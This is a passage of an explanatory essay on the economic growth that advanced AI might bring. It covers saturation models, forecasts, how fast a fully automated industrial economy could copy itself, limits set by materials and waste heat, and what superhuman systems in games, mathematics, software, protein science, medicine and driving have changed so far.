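Y = (τ × P^r + (1 − τ) × I^r)^(1/r)

P is physical output, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ is the weight of the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu set s at 0.6. As AI grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero and output levels off at τ^(1/r) × P. More intelligence then adds almost nothing unless P also grows, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation.

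They expect P to grow much more slowly than I. The price of AI for a given task has been halving about every six months, while the price of the average industrial robot took 30 years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000.

But output could level off at a very high level. Kording and Marinescu's equations, with their standard values, give a ceiling about 18 times the output of an economy with no automation. Part of the gain comes from all the former office workers moving into physical jobs. They chose some of these values to illustrate a pattern in wages, so the figure is an example of how high the ceiling can be, not a forecast. An economy that grew 18-fold in ten years would average about 34% growth a year before levelling off.

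Nobody has measured how easily thinking can replace physical work, so Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity, s, using an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing. If s were above one, for example because video calls could replace most flights, output would have no upper limit.

Their evidence that returns to intelligence are falling is mixed. Among the top 3% of earners, those who earn more score slightly lower on tests of mental ability. Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point a year to growth, even at their height in the 1990s and 2000s. Both findings are consistent with saturation, but neither shows where it begins. Pay at the top depends on luck and ownership as well as ability, and one percentage point is a lot for an economy that usually grows by 2% or 3% a year.

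The model's largest omission is invention. It assumes that intelligence makes better use of existing equipment but never designs better equipment. An average driver with an excavator moves far more earth than the most skilful person with a spade. If greater minds could design machines that produced more from the same materials and labour, both P and the ceiling would rise. How fast people or machines could build the new equipment would depend on materials and energy.

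### Aiming innovation at the bottlenecks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task in fixed proportions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would concentrate on the tasks that limit output, because improving those would pay best. The weak-links formula supports his objection. At s = 0.5, automating a task that accounts for 1% of costs raises output by about 1%. Once the tasks that made up 98% of the original costs are free, the same task accounts for half of the remaining costs, and automating it doubles output.

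A large reward for automating a task does not guarantee success. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that health care and education take a growing share of spending because they resist automation. The reward for automating them has therefore grown too, yet people still do most of the work. This is evidence against the idea that money alone removes bottlenecks, but it is weaker evidence about machines that could learn such work the way people do.

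Coey also questions three of the model's assumptions. It treats AI as ordinary machinery, but a program that does a software engineer's job is closer to an extra worker, and investment could increase the number of such workers quickly. The model also fixes the difficulty of finding ideas at its historical value, although AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Finally, it assumes that people and machines do separate tasks, but a better tool may help a person do the task that is limiting progress. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

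In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey thinks the elasticity hardly matters once people are no longer the weak links. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks robots will match a typical worker at general labour around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's slower case implies that robots will reach this level in the 2040s or later, and he believes this difference in timing explains nearly all of the gap between their forecasts and his. He expects the next weak links to be things like energy.

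Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring an old building and playing professional sport. McCluskey replies that an economy does not need all of these to expand. A robot that can rewire buildings helps to build factories, but a robot footballer doesn't.

His distinction affects what counts as a transformation. People who could buy almost any manufactured object very cheaply might spend most of their money on human carers and live sport. Measured output weights goods and services by their prices, so it could grow slowly even while the number of factories and power stations doubled every year. Weak links of this kind would hold down measured growth without limiting how much machines could change the physical world.

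### What economists forecast

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while the economist Anton Korinek has scenarios in which the economy grows by 18% a year. The difference is about 250-fold, not 25-fold as AI Frontiers states, because Acemoglu's figure covers ten years and Korinek's covers one.

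Acemoglu's figure is so low because he thinks AI can affect only about 5% of output. He considers tasks such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers too dependent on context for AI to learn well. In Korinek's scenarios, by contrast, AI gradually masters harder tasks. Forecasts can also differ widely when they use similar methods. Jones and Tonetti mention that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure.

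A typical forecast is much closer to Acemoglu's than to Korinek's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American growth of only 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium term, according to the same paper.

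The experts forecast higher growth when asked to assume that AI would soon surpass people at many mental and physical tasks. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reports that growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. US growth peaked at just under 20% in 1942, so even matching that record would fall short of explosive growth.

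## Materials, energy and heat as limits on growth

Growth models usually measure output in money, but prices would change drastically if machines made nearly everything. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) instead estimates, industry by industry, how long a fully automated economy would take to build a second copy of itself using steel, copper, concrete and electricity. Damon Binder trained as a physicist and is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

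### How fast an economy could copy itself

Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which list what each of 398 industries buys from the others. For example, steel mills buy ore, coal and electricity, and machine makers buy steel and electronics. He adds figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how fast the equipment wears out.

An imaginary economy with a single product shows how to calculate a growth rate from such tables. Suppose it makes 100 tonnes of goods a year using 90 tonnes of equipment. It uses up 40 tonnes as materials and 10 tonnes to replace worn-out equipment. If it turns the remaining 50 tonnes into new equipment, its stock of equipment grows by 50 ÷ 90, or 56%, in a year.

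With many industries, the same balance must hold for every product:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate, g, at which all industries can grow together, and the mix of industries that achieves it. That mix looks very different from today's economy. Construction would rise from about 5% of output to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

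On the American figures, the doubling time would be about ten months if labour were free and factories stopped only for maintenance. Binder then adds the costs this estimate omits.

| Costs included so far | Doubling time, factories running day and night | Doubling time, factories running today's hours |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 10 months | 14 months |
| Robots and computing | 11 months | 15 months |
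| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 12 months | 16 months |
| Building delays | 14 months | 18 months |
| Consumption | 26 months | 36 months |

Robots and computing add little because Binder expects them to be cheap. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, which it would earn back in six weeks by working almost nonstop at $30 an hour. For computing, he uses the same estimate of the brain's speed as Erdil and Besiroglu, which implies that one $425,000 server could replace more than a hundred workers. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the 11 months in the table would become 18. In a shorter article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

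Poorer metal ores would also slow growth only slightly, lowering its rate by 2% or 3% on their own. Copper miners dug ore containing about 2% copper in 1900 and now dig ore containing about 0.5%. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so a much larger economy would have to mine a great deal more. At ten times today's output, Binder expects miners to be digging ore with only 0.15% copper, using about three times as much equipment per tonne of metal. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mine can sift out. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and the fast-growing economy consists mostly of steel, for which there is plenty of ore.

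Building delays matter more as growth speeds up, because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy expands. Part 3 of the series explains this with another simplified economy. If equipment would grow at a rate k with no delay, and each new piece takes L years to start work, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = k × e^(−g × L)

With a k of 0.79 and a wait of half a year, the growth rate g is 0.59, so output doubles every 14 months. If equipment became ten times as productive but the wait stayed the same, growth would be only about four times as fast. A greater-than-human intelligence that designed much more productive machines would therefore speed up growth by much less than the gain in productivity, unless it also found ways to build the machines sooner.

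Binder assumes that materials wait an average of one month when used for equipment and six months when used for buildings. Since materials go into a building gradually, an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

Consumption makes the largest difference. Every other row of the table assumes that owners consume nothing. For the last row, Binder uses a standard economic model of saving, in which people reinvest slightly more than half of output because returns are high. The economy then doubles every 2.2 years, or grows by about 38% a year, which still counts as explosive.

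Growth is roughly proportional to the share of output that people reinvest, so it would drop below 30% a year if they reinvested less than about 45%. China has invested more than 40% of its output for about two decades, although part of that replaced worn-out equipment. If people reinvested a fifth of output, close to what Americans invest now, the automated economy would double about every six years.

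### When the oil runs short

People have already extracted about half of the world's recoverable oil. Binder estimates that doubling the world's buildings and machines would take 700 billion to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels that remain. A fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times the present size, and coal a far larger one, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate.

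Electricity can replace most of this fuel, but supplying the same energy with power stations and batteries takes more equipment. With factories running day and night, and not counting building delays, Binder's economy doubles in 11 months on fossil fuels. It takes about 17 months on nuclear power and 18 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs analysts project for 2030. Four hours of storage would not last through a winter night, so an economy that ran only on solar power would need more batteries and grow more slowly.

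Allowing for delays, Binder estimates that an all-electric economy would take closer to two years than one to double. The 1.2-year figure therefore applies better to an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel. If people in an all-electric economy reinvested just over half of its output, it would double every three to four years, growing roughly 20% to 25% a year. That is faster than any large country has ever sustained, but not explosive.

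These calculations assume that machines do every job in the mines, factories and building sites, using American methods of 2017 and no new technology beyond the automation itself. Figures from other rich countries give similar results. Weak links would slow this physical growth only if they were in production itself, and even then Binder expects them to leave a lot of room for it. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers freed from the other tasks could move to that one, provided they could learn it.

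### Getting there from today's economy

Today's factories mostly don't make the goods needed to build more factories quickly. In Part 2 of the series, Binder calculates how fast the United States could change its mix of industries without reducing anyone's consumption. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the country makes so little compared with what it would need. Energy output would grow much more slowly. Allowing for realistic delays and saving, it would take four to five years to double, then about two more to double again.

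In the same model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with a 2025 Epoch AI study of the supply of parts for humanoid robots. Epoch AI judged that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. Its comparison with more established kinds of robot gave doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

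This is useful support for the early years of the forecast because it draws on real factories and suppliers, but it is less useful for the later years. A small industry can double quickly by taking motors, chips and engineers from the car and electronics industries, but an industry that already uses most of the world's motors has to wait for new motor factories.

### Cheaper methods and faster machines

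Even without new inventions, an automated economy could copy itself faster by choosing different production methods. Over the last seventy years, manufacturers have replaced workers with machines, which raises output per worker but requires more equipment. Binder points out that if robots did the work at about 8% of today's wages, a 1947 steel mill, with many workers and few machines, could make more sense than a modern one.

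Durable equipment would also lose much of its value. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would soon be a negligible part of the economy. Owners would do better to build cheap machines that wore out quickly. They could also do without offices, canteens and driver's cabs. Binder combines such changes and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if owners reinvest everything.

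A reader commenting on Part 3 got about five weeks from a cruder calculation, mainly by making everything five times smaller. Most industrial processes run faster at a small scale because parts travel less far. But the tiny factories would eventually have to build full-sized ones, and the reader admitted that ovens and electric motors do not speed up this way.

New technology could go further, and Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers what it could do for energy. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to produce as much energy as was used to build it. For today's large solar farms, this is about a year. At that payback time, a fleet of solar panels that supplies the energy for its own expansion cannot grow faster than a continuous rate of 100% per year, even if nothing else limits it.

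Much of the material in a modern solar panel is there so that it can survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a system to last one year. Its panels are thin plastic films containing perovskites, crystals that can absorb most of the useful sunlight in a layer less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. He calculates that the system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes Binder's design as the only public example its staff could think of in which someone worked out a future technology in detail assuming that AI supplies the labour.

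If the factories that made this system took no energy to build, it could double every seven days. Once their energy is included, growth itself becomes a burden, because faster growth means younger factories that have had less time to repay what they cost. For the design with batteries and long power lines, the daily growth rate g satisfies

10.4 × g + 154 × g² = 1

The first term covers the energy that goes directly into the solar power system, and the second covers the factories. Solving for g gives about 0.054, or a doubling time of 13 days, which building delays raise to 16. Across four designs, with and without batteries or long power lines, the doubling time stays between ten days and a month, even with up to 12 days of transport at every step in the supply chain.

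These figures are a lower limit on the doubling time, and they cover only the energy system. With the methods in today's tables, making all energy free would shorten the doubling time of the whole economy only from about seven months to five and a half. Binder accepts that the long, complicated supply chains for robots and computer chips could hold growth back more than energy does. Nobody has built the energy system, and manufacturers do not yet make its panels on a large scale.

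The fast design would soon need more of some elements than miners can now extract profitably. The table gives the amounts in millions of tonnes. One terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, and the world now uses about 18 TW.

| Element | Needed for 18 TW | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.19 at most |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
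| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 980 |

Reserves of caesium and iodine would run short before the system reached 100 TW, and reserves of tin before 1,000 TW. But reserves are only part of the total amount on Earth. Seawater contains far more iodine than the system would need, and Binder expects that engineers could design panels without caesium. The table also doesn't account for the panels' short life. Once growth slowed, the economy would have to recycle or replace nearly the whole system every year just to keep its power supply steady.

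Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also estimate that robot factories could double about once a year with present technology. They expect much faster copying later, and cite fast-breeding organisms as evidence that matter can copy itself within days or weeks. The fastest microalgae double every couple of hours, but as Binder notes, they cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances. Algae build themselves mostly from air, water and a few dissolved minerals, whereas a robot needs dozens of elements from mines around the world. Organisms show that fast copying is physically possible, but they are weak evidence that anything as versatile as an industrial economy could copy itself as fast.

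### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, about 6,000 times the power people use now. After six doublings, human energy use would equal about 1% of that sunlight. That would add about 2.4 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

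A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam use this to estimate how far waste heat would warm the surface:

warming = T × ((1 + q)^(1/4) − 1)

T is the present average temperature, about 288 kelvin, and q is waste heat as a share of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Warming |
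|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0.7 °C |
| 10% | 9 | 7 °C |
| 100% | 13 | 54 °C |

The formula leaves out effects such as melting ice and extra water vapour, which would make the warming worse. Even without them, a few doublings of energy use would turn a mild problem into a catastrophe. An economy that doubled its energy use every 2.2 years would go from 0.7 °C of warming to 7 °C in about seven years.

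Balbi and Lingam conclude that waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year. Faster growth would shorten that time proportionately, to less than 40 years at 30% a year. Better efficiency would only delay the limit, since cutting the waste heat from each activity by nine-tenths would allow only three or four more doublings of activity.

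Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, define a "Kelvin Limit", at which waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. They calculate that energy use growing by 15% a year would reach it in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, argues that people would have less time than that, because the planet would become uninhabitable long before the oceans boiled.

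In another respect, 67 years is too short. Nachtrieb and Smith applied the recent 15% growth rate of data centres to all energy use, but data centres used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If only data centres grew at that rate, the Earth would reach the same limit about 40 years later.

Solar power would put off the problem, because most of the sunlight that panels capture would have become heat anyway. The new heat comes from light that the ground used to reflect. Balbi and Lingam give a formula for this, which becomes the following once it includes the efficiency of the panels:

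new heat per useful watt = (A − a) ÷ (e × (1 − a))

A is the share of light that the ground reflected before the panels covered it, a is the share that the panels reflect, and e is their efficiency. If A is 30%, a is 10% and e is 25%, each useful watt adds about 0.9 watts of new heat. A typical nuclear power station adds about three watts, because it turns only a third of its heat into electricity. Over dark ground or open sea, which reflect about as little light as the panels, solar power would add almost no heat. But Binder calculates that covering all the Earth's land with his panels would supply only about 6,000 TW, around eight doublings above today's use.

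Industry could grow much further in space than on Earth, because its heat would never reach the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith note that several companies already plan to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. Cooling them is hard, because in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiation. A data centre using a billion watts would need about a square kilometre of radiators if they were kept near room temperature. Building them would be a large engineering task, but it is physically possible. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, using the Sun's whole output would allow more than 130 further years of growth at 15% a year.

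### Limits that end growth and limits that prevent it

The table lists these limits in the order a growing economy would meet them. The fourth column gives the years if output and energy use double every 2.2 years. The last column gives the years if both grow 2.1% a year, the average growth in energy use since 1964.

| Limit | Size compared with today | Doublings | Years at one doubling every 2.2 years | Years at 2.1% a year |
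|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil for building new equipment | 2 times | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Caesium for the fast solar design | 3 times | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Copper from ordinary ores | 10 times | 3 | 7 | 110 |
| Waste heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight | 60 times | 6 | 13 | 190 |
| Solar panels on all land | 300 times | 8 | 18 | 270 |
| Boiling point at the Earth's surface | 22,000 times | 14 | 32 | 470 |
| The Sun's whole output | 20 trillion times | 44 | 97 | 1,400 |

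The economy would take a few years longer to reach each limit if it first had to change its mix of industries. Oil, caesium and copper have substitutes, so shortages would slow growth rather than end it. Substitution can't avoid the heat that energy use produces, but this heat becomes a serious problem only after energy use has grown about 60-fold. Energy use has grown about 30-fold since 1800, so an economy that stopped growing after a 60-fold increase would still have changed more in 13 years than the human economy did in the previous two centuries.

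Erdil and Besiroglu considered physical limits such as the speed of light and Landauer's limit, and found no plausible way for any of them to stop explosive growth at an early stage. The figures for materials and heat support this conclusion, but they also imply that explosive growth on Earth could last only a decade or two before people had to stop it, move it into space or accept a much hotter planet.

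The obstacles that could prevent such growth altogether would arise early. Robots might be unable to do some of the work, owners might consume most of what the machines made, or governments might forbid the factories. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that allowed the machines would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. The input-output tables provide no evidence for or against that judgement. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible, but not much about how likely it is.

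## What machines that already surpass people have changed

Growth models and calculations about factories describe machines that nobody has built yet. Machines that already outperform people at particular tasks provide a partial test of what greater minds could do, because we can see what changed after they surpassed people. None of them is a greater-than-human intelligence, but their tasks range from board games, which need nothing from the outside world, to medicine, where progress depends on how quickly patients' bodies respond, so we can also see how much the physical world slows things down.

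### Chess and Go

In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, lost a match to a program running on an ordinary desktop computer. Much stronger programs now run on phones. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired three years later, saying that even the best human could not defeat such a machine.

Chess and Go programs that surpass people have changed how people play. Chess organisers stopped adjourning long games overnight because a computer could find the best moves by morning. In Go, Minkyu Shin and three colleagues used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of play had barely changed for decades but rose soon after AlphaGo's victory, and that players also tried more moves that nobody had played before.

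Machines that surpass people at games such as chess have changed almost nothing outside those games. People still compete for the world titles, and Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Even within chess, there is little left to gain from stronger play, since nearly every top-level game of correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, ends in a draw.

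A machine can also be better than any human at a game and still have weaknesses that a good human player would not. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional, by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Another program had discovered this tactic, which a good human player would have noticed. Games are strong evidence that ability can exceed the human level, but they are a poor guide to how greater ability affects the world, because little outside a game depends on who wins.

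### Mathematics and algorithms

Mathematics also needs little besides thought, but other fields can use its results. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known questions in mathematics, including these three.

| Question | Open since | Answer | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the zeros of the zeta function lie where Riemann expected? | 1859 | Yes | Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude |
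| Does every bounded operator on a Hilbert space have an invariant subspace? | 1954 or earlier | No | Claude |
| Does a Fourier transform of n numbers need about n × log n steps? | 1965 | No | An OpenAI model |

The prime numbers are scattered along the number line in a seemingly irregular way, and the irregularities depend on where the zeta function equals zero. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even numbers, all these points lie on a single line. If they do, a standard formula for the number of primes below a given size can never be far wrong. For primes below a trillion, the error would be at most about 1.1 million. People have counted 37,607,912,018 primes in that range, and the formula is off by 38,263.

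The proof extends that guarantee to numbers too large to check by counting. But mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, as Understanding AI notes, and many had published results that depended on it. Those results are now certain, though people who already relied on them do not need to do anything differently.

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had made progress on a related question, but that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Claude proved it in about six weeks. Alpöge steered Claude towards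 promising approaches, and by the end Claude had far surpassed him.

Bostrom's 2014 book describes an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware in an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The actual proof of this famously hard problem required better use of existing computers, not vastly more matter and energy.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than a person could read, yet specialists certified it the next day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library, and that separate programs then checked the proof. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025)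 describes the earlier project in which people wrote that statement.

Such work used to be much slower. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) recalls that putting major proofs into Lean took teams of volunteers, even when Tao was leading the project. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich describes software engineers giving up a few hours at weekends to formalise the prime number theorem, a much weaker result about primes that people first proved in 1896. Others soon shortened the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines, and in one version to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

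The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which are rules that move the points of a space in a regular way. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has at least one such line, provided that complex numbers are allowed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator also has an invariant subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, in Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space that physicists use to describe quantum systems.

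Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts earlier attempts to solve the invariant subspace problem. In 1954 Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved that one important class of operators always has an invariant subspace. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without one, but only in a broader family of spaces. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer for Hilbert space was yes, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew their proof.

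On 14 November 2026, Claude found an operator with no invariant subspace, and the proof takes only five pages. The operator is the limit of a sequence of simpler ones that act on larger and larger finite spaces. Nine days earlier, Claude had read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier version of the problem, and it then connected the pieces differently. Like human researchers, machines can evidently build on one another's published work, and they can do it within days.

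A computer can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check of both. Three independent programs accepted the proof, and the formal statement concerns Hilbert space, so the result does not repeat what Enflo and Read had shown. It also means that two papers from 2023, one by Enflo, reached the wrong answer.

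A Fourier transform takes a list of measurements, such as the air pressure during a sound recording, and works out how much of each frequency is present. Wifi, music files and medical scanners all use it, as IBM Research explains in *The fast Fourier transform, how and why it works*. The obvious method takes about n² steps for n measurements. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published one that takes about n × log n. For a million measurements, that is 20 million steps instead of a trillion. In September 2026 an OpenAI model found a method that takes about

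n × (log n)^(1 − δ)

steps, where δ is a small positive number. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, used OpenAI's software to raise δ very slightly, to about 0.00302, and checked the result in Lean. At that value, and ignoring fixed overheads, the new method saves 0.8% of the steps for a million measurements. If there were as many measurements as atoms in the observable universe, it would save 1.6%. To halve the work, the number of measurements would have to be a number with about 10⁹⁹ digits.

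In November, OpenAI replaced the power 1 − δ with one that can be arbitrarily close to a half, and proved that no method of the same general type can go below a half. OpenAI has proofs of both results in Lean, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. For a million measurements, the square root of the logarithm is about 4.5, compared with 20 for the logarithm, but fixed overheads could easily cancel that advantage.

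A result with no direct use can still lead to others. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n × log n steps. Spektrum's *Die schnellste Art zu multiplizieren* reported in 2019 that two mathematicians had found a method this fast and proved that no faster one was possible, but they had proved only the first claim. In 2026 an OpenAI model got slightly below n × log n. Soon afterwards, *Improved Exact and Approximate Quantum Fourier Transforms from Multiplication* (Kayal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) showed how to use faster multiplication to shorten a routine that many quantum algorithms use.

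The machines still fail more often than they succeed. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) reports that OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and published 372 groups of results in October. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average. So the model left roughly nine in ten problems unsolved after a brief attempt, although some groups cover more than one problem.

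Some mathematicians doubt that the machines have new ideas. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said in a September AFP report in La Nación, *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos*, that AI widens the range of what people can prove but not the range of ideas they can explore. The evidence since then is mixed. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis used many familiar ideas, but that the full proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

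According to Defector, these breakthroughs do not yet matter for ordinary people's lives. Such a delay is normal for mathematics. Riemann presented a new kind of geometry in 1854, and it became essential to physics only when Einstein used it in general relativity 61 years later. Machines that also did the physics and engineering might shorten such delays, though they would still have to wait for experiments. Defector also mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

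### Software

Software affects the world more directly than pure mathematics, because people use it to run companies and hospitals, but a computer can still do most of the testing. In 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and he was the only engineer supervising Claude. One programmer writing 50 finished lines a day would need more than 40 years to write that much, although translating a program is quicker than inventing one. Translation suits a machine particularly well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do.

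In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, shared building blocks for other programs. The best-known earlier project of this kind, on the core of an operating system called seL4, took 20 person-years. The two are not quite comparable because the seL4 team proved that the entire core does what its specification requires, while some of the new proofs rule out only certain faults on inputs up to a fixed size. But even at one person-year per library, the work would have taken three people their whole careers, and few owners of free software could have paid for it.

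Machines can therefore speed up work people were already doing and bring about work they would never have done. But a safer software library protects only those who install it, and organisations can take months to update their systems.

### Proteins, medicines and cars

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Determining one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had determined in half a century. Two of the people behind AlphaFold shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

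AlphaFold's fast predictions of protein shapes are an impressive example of thought replacing experiments, but the program learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had spent decades finding. An equally capable program would have had far less to learn from in 1980.

Medicine has changed much less than the study of proteins. Knowing a protein's shape can help researchers predict which molecules will attach to it, but not whether blocking the protein will cure anyone or what else those molecules will do in the body. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, mostly because they don't work well enough or are too harmful.

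Testing rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has taken much longer than designing it. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months. People first took the drug in 2021. The first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, received it on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would bring the time spent testing in people to eight or nine years. Even if the AI had designed the drug in an afternoon, the whole process would be only about 15% shorter.

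Better thinking could help more by raising the share of new drugs that succeed in trials. If half succeeded instead of a tenth, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines. Too few AI-designed drugs have finished their trials for anyone to know whether they succeed more often.

Driverless cars have to deal with roads, weather and other people all at once. Google began its project, now called Waymo, in 2009. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Its analysis covered over 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Those miles are less than a hundredth of 1% of the more than three trillion that Americans drive each year.

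Evidence about the safety of self-driving cars can accumulate only as fast as the cars drive. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. Rare mistakes also affect what regulators allow. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. A car can be much safer than people on average and, like KataGo, still make mistakes that a person would not. A more intelligent driver would not shorten journeys much either, since it would face the same traffic and speed limits.

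### When people have to check

A machine's result can also go unnoticed at first. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a paper by one of its models about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The summary mentioned in passing the model's proof that circuits for a different task, checking whether a list contains any repeats, must grow faster than the list does. Researchers had sought a result of this kind for decades. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), outside researchers spotted this proof, which OpenAI had missed. One of them, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, thinks it may matter more than the paper's main result.

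Journals, conferences and websites face the same shortage of readers. In October 2026 arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, limited each person to two submissions a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. The total still rose in October, to 42,152.

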